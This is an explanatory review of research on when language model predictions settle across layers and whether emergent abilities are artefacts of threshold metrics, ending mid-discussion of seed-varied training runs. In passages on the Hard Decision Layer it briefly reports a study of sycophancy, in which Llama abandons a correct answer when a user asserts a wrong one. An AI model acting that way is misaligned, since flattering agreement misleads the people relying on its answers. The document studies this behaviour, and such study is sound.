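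These averages cover only correct answers, from 409 prompts for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. The contrast may therefore partly reflect which facts were in each group. When the models answered wrongly, multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers, but the third token still settled at an earlier layer than the first.

Averages of 5 and 20 layers are compatible with both tokens that jump and tokens that climb slowly. But Gupta and colleagues plot the mean layer at which tokens first cross each of several rank limits, which gives some evidence of how long the climb takes. If the means for a lenient limit and for rank 1 cover the same tokens, the difference between them is the average number of layers a token takes to climb from one to the other. This average can still mix quick climbs with slow ones. Rank is also an uneven scale, since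 a tiny rise in score can lift a token past dozens of others with similar scores. Gupta and colleagues draw on a separate patching experiment for their stronger claim that models pass through a "phase transition" when they answer multiple-choice questions.

### Harder questions and wrong answers

Function words and facts differ in many ways besides difficulty. Curth and colleagues could vary difficulty alone by using puzzles about family relations. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to conclude that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Stories in the main test need up to ten steps, and there were 100 stories of each length.

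In four of the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length and never rose far. Training on the puzzles could create the difference. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, accuracy rose later for longer chains, especially in the larger of these models. When they trained only the attention parts, accuracy still rose at similar depths for all chain lengths.

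These layer curves are still averages, one for each number of steps. Fixing the number of steps removes one reason for the timing to vary, so each curve should be closer to a typical per-token curve than a pooled average would be. But stories of equal length combine different relations, so the timing may still vary, and a gradual rise in the average over 100 stories could come from 100 abrupt jumps at different layers.

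The settling layer can be a poor guide to when a model works out the answer. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to half the time at intermediate layers, but only 10 per cent of the time at the last layer. Its final prediction was often a blank line of underscores, perhaps because its training had prepared it for prompts in another format. In those cases, the settling layer is where the underscores became the top prediction, which may be long after the model had worked out the family relation.

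Kim and colleagues used a tuned lens to test whether wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones, as they might if models use more layers on hard questions. Across five models and 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, the correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 97 per cent of the comparisons but below 0.3 in 80 per cent. A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 per cent of the variation, so late settling is a weak predictor of a wrong answer. In two of the five models, the gap in settling layer between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on the tasks that the model did best.

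The averaged curves of Kim and colleagues rise abruptly, and at similar layers for right and wrong answers. This makes them more informative than the gradual averages in Hu's study. If the curves for individual questions rise without reversals and over a similar range, the abrupt average is evidence that the probabilities of individual answers also change steeply. It is weaker evidence for an abrupt decision, because softmax can turn an even rise in the logit margin into a steep rise in probability. The questions also all have single-letter answers, and this shared format may make their curves rise at more similar layers than those for ordinary text.

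### The order of the runners-up

Lioubashevski and colleagues claim most directly that individual predictions change in discrete steps. They extended the settling layer to the tokens in second to fifth place by measuring when each position in the ranking stops changing. In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. They propose that the model works on one position at a time and makes a discrete switch to the next when it finishes.

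Over 60,000 tokens of news text, the average order matched this account, but the tendency in individual cases was weak. The score for each case runs from −1 to 1 and treats ties as disagreements. It averaged 0.187, so only about 59 per cent of the pairs of positions settled in the predicted order. The tendency is not due to chance, since shuffling the layers 1,000 times never produced an average that high. But a GPT-2 XL with random weights also showed it, with an average of 0.082.

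Gradual convergence could produce this order without any switch. Suppose four tokens have scores of 10, 7, 6.5 and 6.2, and each remaining layer adjusts the scores by less than the layer before. Once the remaining adjustments to each score add up to less than 1, the first token can't lose its lead, but the second and third can still swap. Second place settles later, and third place later still, because the gaps between those scores are smaller. If scores are usually closer together further down the ranking, the positions will tend to settle in order in both trained and untrained models.

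Lioubashevski and colleagues also tried to make predictions settle earlier by intervening in the model. They chose 200 pairs of positions in the same text for which GPT-2 XL predicted the same next word but settled at least ten layers apart. In one pair, the model settled on "artist" at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They copied the vector from a layer at the early-settling position into the next layer at the late-settling one, and checked whether the prediction there settled at once. It did in a high percentage of cases when the vector came from the layer where the early-settling position had settled or a later one, but almost never when it came from an earlier layer.

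*Looking Beyond the Top-1* compares this result to a step function and argues that it challenges the view that layers refine a prediction little by little. The step is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper aligns every trial on the layer where the top-ranked token last changed. By definition, the copied vector ranks some other token first just before that layer and ranks "artist" first from that layer on. The trials would divide the same way if "artist" had overtaken the other tokens gradually. The experiment does show that the vector at one position carries enough information to determine the prediction at another. The abstract of the paper's 2025 conference version still describes the settling of each token as a discrete task.

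### Convergence in a looped model

Ordinary models have different weights in every layer, so a late change in a prediction may reflect what the late layers do. A looped model runs the same block of layers repeatedly, which makes it easier to watch a prediction converge. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a looped model with 57 million parameters and a four-layer block on educational web text. The number of passes through the block varied during training and averaged about eight. Logan compared each token's predicted distributions after successive passes and counted the token as still changing if the KL divergence between the two distributions was above 0.001.

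| Pass | Mean KL divergence from previous pass | Tokens still changing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

According to Logan, the median token converges at about pass 6. In the table, pass 7 is the first at which more than half of the tokens meet the test, meaning their predictions have hardly changed since pass 6. One token in ten is still changing at pass 8.

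Tokens differ enough that stopping early on some of them saves computation. A rule that stopped work on each token once its prediction was stable used an average of 4.94 passes and matched the quality of eight. Words needed the most passes on average (4.25) and spaces the fewest (3.58), a difference of less than one pass. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, numerals needed the most. The main results come from a single training run, so these details may not carry over to other models.

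The table's two columns differ in how sudden the change looks. The share of tokens still changing drops from 73 to 10 per cent in two passes, which looks like a distinct stage of convergence. Over the same two passes, the mean divergence shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 per pass, much as it does before and after. If every token's divergence shrank at that steady rate, a token that started with 2.6 times the divergence of another would meet the test one pass later, and tokens with a sevenfold range of starting values would all meet it within about two passes of each other. We can't tell from the mean whether individual tokens behave this regularly. If they do, none of them changes suddenly at passes 7 and 8, and the steep drop comes from counting how many have crossed a fixed limit.

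## How a threshold makes gradual change look abrupt

Top-1 accuracy also applies a fixed threshold, a logit margin of zero. It records only the sign of the margin, so a margin that rises by the same amount at every layer appears as one sudden change when it crosses zero.

### One margin, several curves

Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that the right answer has a single rival. The logit margin starts at −8 and gains 0.5 at every layer:

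$$m(l) = -8 + 0.5\,l.$$

The margin $m$ reaches zero at layer 16 and +8 at layer 32, so the top-1 prediction is wrong up to layer 15, tied at layer 16 and right from layer 17 on. With two options, softmax gives the right token a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. If an answer consists of five tokens whose margins all follow this line, and the model samples each one independently, the probability of an exact match is $p^5$.

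| Layer | Margin | Top-1 | Probability | Log-probability | Exact match, five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | Wrong | 0.0003 | −8.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −4 | Wrong | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.00 |
| 12 | −2 | Wrong | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.03 |
| 20 | +2 | Right | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| 24 | +4 | Right | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.91 |
| 32 | +8 | Right | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 1.00 |

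The margin rises gradually, taking almost 26 layers to cover the middle 80 per cent of its increase. But the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in about nine layers, and the exact match does so in fewer than seven.

The choice of metric also moves the apparent boundary. By layer 16, the log-probability has made 91 per cent of its total rise, while the exact match has made 3 per cent. A researcher using log-probability could conclude that the model does most of its computation in the first half of its layers, while one using exact match could conclude that it does nearly all of it in the second half.

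Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* that if a score climbs towards 1, its pass/fail version jumps where the score crosses the threshold, however small the score's individual steps are. They state the theorem for models of increasing size, the setting of the dispute over emergent abilities, but the argument works for any ordered series of scores, including one taken layer by layer.

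They also show that an exact match on $k$ independent parts, each right with probability $s$, succeeds with probability $s^k$, so it stays low until each part is nearly reliable. For an even chance of success, each of five tokens must be right with probability 0.87, and each of a hundred tokens with probability 0.993. In the worked example, a longer answer therefore mostly delays the apparent boundary. The score reaches one half at layer 16 for one token, at about layer 20 for five and at about layer 26 for a hundred. The rise also gets steeper, but not by much. Its steepest slope is 12.5 percentage points a layer for one token and 16.7 for five, and it never exceeds 18.4 for any number of tokens, because each token's probability rises more slowly as it nears 1.

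### When examples cross together

Over many examples, the mean of a pass/fail score is the share of examples above the threshold, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Averaging therefore spreads the individual steps across the layers where examples cross the threshold. A threshold makes change look more abrupt and averaging makes it look more gradual, so whether the final curve looks abrupt depends on how close together the crossings are.

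Suppose every margin rises by 0.5 logits per layer but the examples start from different levels. An example that starts one logit lower crosses the threshold two layers later. If the margins at a given layer have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ logits and all rise by $r$ logits per layer, the crossing layers have a standard deviation of $\sigma/r$. At 0.5 logits per layer, a standard deviation of 4 logits in the margins becomes 8 layers in the crossings, and 0.5 logits becomes one layer.

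The table compares these two groups with examples whose margins jump from −8 to +8 in a single layer. In all four groups, the crossings are normally distributed around layer 16.

| Each margin | Spread of crossings | Accuracy at layers 12, 16, 20 | Mean margin at layers 12, 16, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 0.5 a layer | 8 layers | 31%, 50%, 69% | −2, 0, +2 |
| Leaps from −8 to +8 | 8 layers | 31%, 50%, 69% | −3.1, 0, +3.1 |
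| Gains 0.5 a layer | 1 layer | 0%, 50%, 100% | −2, 0, +2 |
| Leaps from −8 to +8 | 1 layer | 0%, 50%, 100% | −8, 0, +8 |

Mean accuracy depends only on how the crossings are spread across layers. A jump in it is good evidence that many examples cross at about the same layer, but not that any single margin jumps. When the crossings coincide, the mean margin shows whether individual margins jump, because averaging preserves a jump that all examples share. When the crossings are spread out, mean accuracy and the mean margin both look much the same whether individual margins jump or change gradually, so only checking individual margins can distinguish the two.

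The ratio $\sigma/r$ can also be used to infer how fast margins change from how abruptly accuracy jumps. If margins have a spread of 4 logits just before they cross the threshold, they can only cross within a layer or so of each other if each layer moves them by about 4 logits. So a jump in accuracy implies a fast change in the margins when the margins start far apart. But a researcher has to know the spread in logits to draw that conclusion, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

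### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) argue in *The Hard Decision Layer* that a language model commits to its answer to a multiple-choice question at one fixed layer, which they call the Hard Decision Layer. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B (36 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Granite-3.3-2B (40 layers). The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, QASC, which requires combining facts, and two harder academic sets, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They drew 100 random questions from each set, cut every question to four options and told the models to reply with only a letter.

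At each layer, they applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and ranked the four option letters against each other. They then traced the rank of the letter the model eventually chose. This rank is 1 at the last layer by definition, and it averages 2.5 at any layer where the ranking is unrelated to the eventual choice. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer at which the average rank falls the most.

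The table gives five of the 16 combinations. The figures after ± are standard deviations across questions. The last column is inferred from the mean and standard deviation of the ranks. Because the ranks are whole numbers from 1 to 4, these two figures limit how many of the 100 questions can have rank 1.

| Model and dataset | Layer | Accuracy before and after | Mean rank just before | Mean rank at the layer | Chosen letter already first |
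|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26, 0.87 | 2.42 ± 1.07 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 99 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 25 | 0.24, 0.40 | 2.22 ± 1.11 | 1.05 ± 0.26 | 96 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 20 | 0.45, 0.68 | 1.97 ± 1.08 | 1.36 ± 0.66 | 71–74 |
| Granite, CommonsenseQA | 32 | 0.30, 0.56 | 2.45 ± 1.20 | 1.73 ± 1.01 | 55–65 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25, 0.45 | 2.72 ± 1.11 | 1.97 ± 1.05 | 39–53 |

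On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's final choice moves into first place at the same layer for most questions. A mean rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the chosen letter ranks first on 99 questions and second on one. One layer earlier, the ranks are close to random, and at most about 34 of the eventual choices can be in first place. At least 65 of the 100 choices therefore reach first place in a single layer, which an average of changes scattered across layers couldn't produce.

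Llama on MMLU-Pro is different. The mean rank of its final choice also falls most steeply at one layer, layer 18, but only from 2.72 to 1.97. After that drop, another letter still ranks above the final choice on roughly half of the questions (between 47 and 61), so layer 18 doesn't fix the answer for a typical question in this set. On the other three datasets, between 60 and 69 of Llama's final choices rank first at its steepest layer, a clear majority but far fewer than Qwen's 93 to 99.

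The accuracy figures are a poor guide to this difference. Qwen gains only 16 points on SuperGPQA, fewer than Llama's 20 on MMLU-Pro, although 96 of its choices are already settled. Most of its answers are wrong, and settling on a wrong answer doesn't raise accuracy. It is also somewhat unclear what the accuracies measure, because one caption describes them as averages over all the layers on either side of the boundary, another describes them as values for single layers, and some of the same numbers appear under both.

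### What the ranks leave open

A letter's rank doesn't show the margin by which it leads or trails the others. Suppose that up to layer 24 the logits of Qwen's four letters differ by much less than half a logit, in an order unrelated to the final choice, and that the chosen letter then gains half a logit on its rivals at every layer from 25 to 36. The chosen letter would move into first place at layer 25 in almost every question. The mean rank would collapse at that layer, as it does in the study, but the margin would only begin a steady climb, making a twelfth of its total change there.

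The ranks rule out some gradual accounts, such as one in which the eventual choice trails all three rivals and closes the gap bit by bit. In that case it would rank near the bottom just before the boundary, but it ranked about where chance would put it. Relative to the differences among the letters, the chosen letter's advantage in Qwen must have grown from negligible to large within one layer. The size of that advantage in logits is unknown.

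The way the models handle letters makes a continued climb plausible. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) copied the vector at the last position from one prompt into another with a different correct letter. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the copied vector switched the prediction to the first prompt's letter from layer 24 onwards. But the largest increases in that letter's logit and probability came later, at layers 26 and 29. The researchers measured both because each can mislead. Logits show when a layer pushes a letter down, even if softmax keeps its probability near zero throughout. Probabilities show whether a rise is specific to that letter or shared by the whole vocabulary.

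Another weakness in the definition of the Hard Decision Layer is that every curve has a steepest layer, even one that declines evenly with a little noise, and the definition sets no minimum fall. The important measure is therefore the share of the remaining distance to rank 1 that the model covers in that layer. Qwen covers 99 per cent of it on CommonsenseQA, Mistral 63 per cent on the same questions, Llama 44 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and Granite only 34 per cent on SuperGPQA, where its mean rank falls from 2.12 to 1.74.

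The layer isn't quite fixed either. It is the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, but on SuperGPQA it moves from 32 to 33 in Granite and from 18 to 23 in Llama, a shift of about a sixth of the model's depth. If a rank curve has two falls of similar size, a few questions can change which one is steepest, and that may be what happened in Llama. Samples of 100 questions are small enough for this, since an accuracy of 0.4 has a standard error of about 5 points.

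### Evidence for a real boundary

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal have more evidence than the steepest point of a curve. The same layer stands out in all four sets of questions for two of the models, and in three of the four for the others, which random noise wouldn't produce. The layer also stayed at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama when they gave the models three or five options instead of four, and when they labelled the options with Arabic or Roman numerals. Roman numerals did make the change less abrupt. With them, Qwen's accuracy on QASC went from 0.27 to 0.57 at the boundary and reached 0.77 by the last layer, whereas with letters it went from 0.31 to 0.70 and ended at 0.72.

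They also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions for each dataset. The layer did not change in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from 23 to 18, in line with Llama's other datasets. This is some evidence that the boundary is stable, but the training was light. It made a single pass through the questions and adjusted the weights only through small added matrices.

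More thorough training leaves the mechanism largely unchanged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. It looked for the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that bring the answer to the last position. Nine of the ten strongest were the same in both versions, and their average effect was almost identical. Llama therefore probably acquires the boundary during its original training. This doesn't establish the Hard Decision Layer study's claim that the boundary is a property of the architecture. Llama and Mistral both have 32 layers, but their boundaries are two layers apart.

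Chen and colleagues also took a measurement that is continuous, unlike the ranks. They ran each question twice, the second time with the letters of the right option and a wrong option swapped. They then copied the last position's vector from the original run into the swapped run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the logit difference between the two letters moved back towards its original value. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. In Llama the median stayed below 0.1 up to layer 16, then rose above 0.66 within two layers. Mistral showed the same pattern one layer later. No prompt had reached half recovery by the layer before the rise, so the median was not hiding any early cases.

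They number layers from 0, so Llama's first layer after the flat stretch is its eighteenth. The Hard Decision Layer is also the eighteenth if Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal number layers from 1, as their formulas do. In Mistral the two methods differ by one layer. This close agreement is the best evidence that the boundary in these models is more than an effect of ranking, but it comes only from questions that the model answered correctly, tracking every swap of letters or option texts, before switching to a wrong answer when the user asserted it. The timing might vary more on questions where the model handles the letters less reliably.

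Comparing a threshold metric with a continuous one gives mixed results outside multiple choice. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. At each layer, he averaged the last-position vectors of all questions with the same answer, and counted a question as readable if the average closest to its vector was the one for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of readable questions rose from 32 per cent at layer 14 to 71 per cent at layer 15. The other three models had similar one-layer jumps.

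The nearest-or-not test is pass/fail, so Rana also measured how tightly the vectors cluster, using the ratio of the distances between answers to the scatter within them. This ratio grew 16- to 25-fold over the depth of the models. On a log scale, the two layers around the jump contributed 16 to 32 per cent of the growth, compared with the 5 to 13 per cent expected from an even rise. Growth was about two or three times faster at the jump, but most of it happened in other layers, and the clusters kept tightening for about ten layers afterwards.

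### What arrives at the boundary

Llama's answers to Rana's open questions became readable three layers before its option letters reached their final order. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect such a delay if a model picks an option first and looks up its letter afterwards. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs of this sequence in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option at several positions in the prompt. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the position where the model has to answer.

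Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in order. At the line break, the same probes still identified the winning text but not its new letter. At the answer position, late layers carried the new letter. A sudden change at the last position may therefore be the letter arriving for an option the model had already chosen at an earlier position.

Chen and colleagues found another influence before the boundary. When a user asserts a wrong answer, that opinion begins to affect the last position at about layer 12 in Llama, five layers before the logit lens shows any preference among the letters. "Decision" is therefore too strong a term for a layer that researchers have located only by ranking letters at the last position.

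The format probably also explains much of the shared timing. On every multiple-choice prompt in the Hard Decision Layer study, the model has to answer with one of the same few letters at the same point in the same template. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked Qwen across its written solutions to mathematics problems, the top-ranked token still tended to settle around layer 25, but the boundary was less distinct. On ordinary encyclopedia text, Balogh found that GPT-2 Small's logit-lens accuracy rose by no more than 7 points at any layer, while Qwen's rose by 61 points at one layer on CommonsenseQA.

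## The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers who compare models of different sizes have argued over pass/fail scores since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

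One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, scores stayed close to zero in the smaller versions and jumped at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly beat guessing.

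Wei and colleagues noted that exact-match scoring can make a series of small gains look like a jump. On six of the tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers fell even at sizes where their scores were still near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

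### How smooth loss could produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the scoring their main explanation. They start from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. Loss here means cross-entropy per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. As an illustration, they let it follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

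$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The probability of getting a token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(N)}.$$

An exact match on $k$ independent tokens has a probability of about $p(N)^k$. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that need adding, deleting or replacing to correct the answer, is about $k\,(1-p(N))$. It is proportional to the error rate, so it improves as smoothly as $p$ does.

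Multiple-choice grading is a threshold metric, like top-1 accuracy, so it can produce a jump even when the answer is a single letter. The size of the test also matters, because a test with $n$ questions can't register an accuracy between 0 and $1/n$. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. The two-option grade in this table treats $p$ as the probability of the right option.

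| Parameters | Loss | $p$ | Two-option grade | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

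The ten-token scores are the five-token scores moved down one row, because doubling the answer length doubles the exponent in $p^k = e^{-k\mathcal{L}}$ and making the model ten times larger halves it. Under a power law, a longer answer therefore delays the rise without making it steeper when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as it usually is. Longer answers look more "emergent" because the flat early part of the curve covers more of the models that exist.

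How steeply exact match rises depends on how fast the loss falls. In this example, exact match never rises faster than about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. To attribute a steeper jump to exact match alone, one would have to show that the loss on that task falls faster than in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but found that treating them as independent matched the shape of the published curves.

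### Rescoring the models

The researchers tested the argument on the four public GPT-3 models (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^k$ predicts.

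Four models give only a rough idea of a curve's shape. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a jump in edit distance somewhere between them would have been hard to distinguish from a steady rise. The four did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where Wei and colleagues had found the jump in arithmetic. The extra test questions are stronger evidence, because they show that the small models had some of the ability that a coarser test had not detected.

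For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics appeared in the list, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 per cent of the entries. The 92 per cent share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, since a common metric would appear often in any list. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many tasks are scored on several metrics, and that emergence rarely appeared on the others. They add that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, a few jumps would appear by chance.

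Schaeffer et al. (2023) could rescore some of LaMDA's tasks because its outputs were public. When they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps in performance disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they had to get several right at once. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer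 and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Exact answers and useful forecasts

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for 37 is of little use. Wei accepted that a smoother score would be valuable if it could forecast exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The post also gives a counterexample in which models converted words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, and the cross-entropy curve itself bent sharply at a certain model size.

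Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning resembles the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin the result. People also often can't divide a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Neither reply disputes the arithmetic of $p^k$, so part of the disagreement is about whether "ability" should mean the underlying skill or success at the whole task.

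Forecasting proved harder than one might expect from the 2023 argument. In a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they measured the right answer's probability as a share of the total for the listed options, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. That percentage was no higher for the Brier score, and it was lower for accuracy.

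A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A right answer with a probability of 0.4 is scored as correct if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one wrong option has 0.6. The probabilities of wrong options can vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the right answer the same probability, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that these variations don't cancel out when averaged over questions. So a continuous metric can remove an apparent jump and still be a poor basis for a forecast. Even if the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, its margin over the most probable wrong option may not.

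### A tipping point in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the mirage argument most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the model's average loss on its training text, rather than against size. Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

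On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which they began to rise. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam sets with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the tipping point remained.

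The Brier score improved before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may mean only that the model has stopped favouring one letter.

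They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which the jump had disappeared. The published Brier scores are low, which suggests that they were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. The smooth curves would then show the smaller models approaching the score for uniform guessing and the largest one passing it, which is close to what Wei and colleagues had claimed.

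This is a good reason to doubt the LaMDA result, but the scores don't jump at the tipping point. They are flat above a loss of 2.2 and climb gradually below it. Du and colleagues therefore have better evidence that one can't extrapolate from weak models than that abilities arrive all at once. For the mathematics problems they report only exact match, so the argument about $p^k$ still applies there. The loss on their horizontal axis is also an average over all the training text, and a smooth fall in that average can hide many separate learning events.

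### Questions of unequal difficulty

The mirage argument's treatment of multiple-choice tests is a weak point. A benchmark score averages many questions, so, like mean accuracy across layers, it jumps only if most of them change at about the same point. Suppose the model sizes at which questions flip from wrong to right have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Model size would then have to increase roughly 370-fold for the score to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its rise. That is most of the 500-fold range covered by the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

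The questions in MMLU range from school subjects to professional exams, so one would expect models to start answering them correctly at very different sizes. If the average score still rises sharply, the grading rule alone can't explain it. The questions might all depend on one skill, such as answering with a letter, or several trends might cancel out until models reach a certain size.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found evidence of such cancellation. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the right option relative to the other options. As model size increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. The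 two trends roughly offset each other in smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat. The overall score began to rise at about the point where performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

One hard question asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would have been right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse here than one that guesses.

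Part of the pattern may come from the sorting, because Wu and Lo ranked the questions by the scores of the models below the apparent threshold, so questions on which those models happened to guess badly would land in the hard group. Even so, the overall continuous scores on MMLU and on an arithmetic task rose sharply after the threshold, and changing the metric replaced a jump with a smooth rise only on a set of questions in Persian.

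### Two clusters of training runs

Most graphs of ability against size show one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 runs at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that mostly failed and one of runs that mostly succeeded.

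To check whether exact match had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error. For each problem $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the loss on the worst token of the answer, and then averaged over problems:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \mathcal{L}_i(x).$$

This error changes by only a small amount if the loss on every token changes by a small amount. The clusters were still there.

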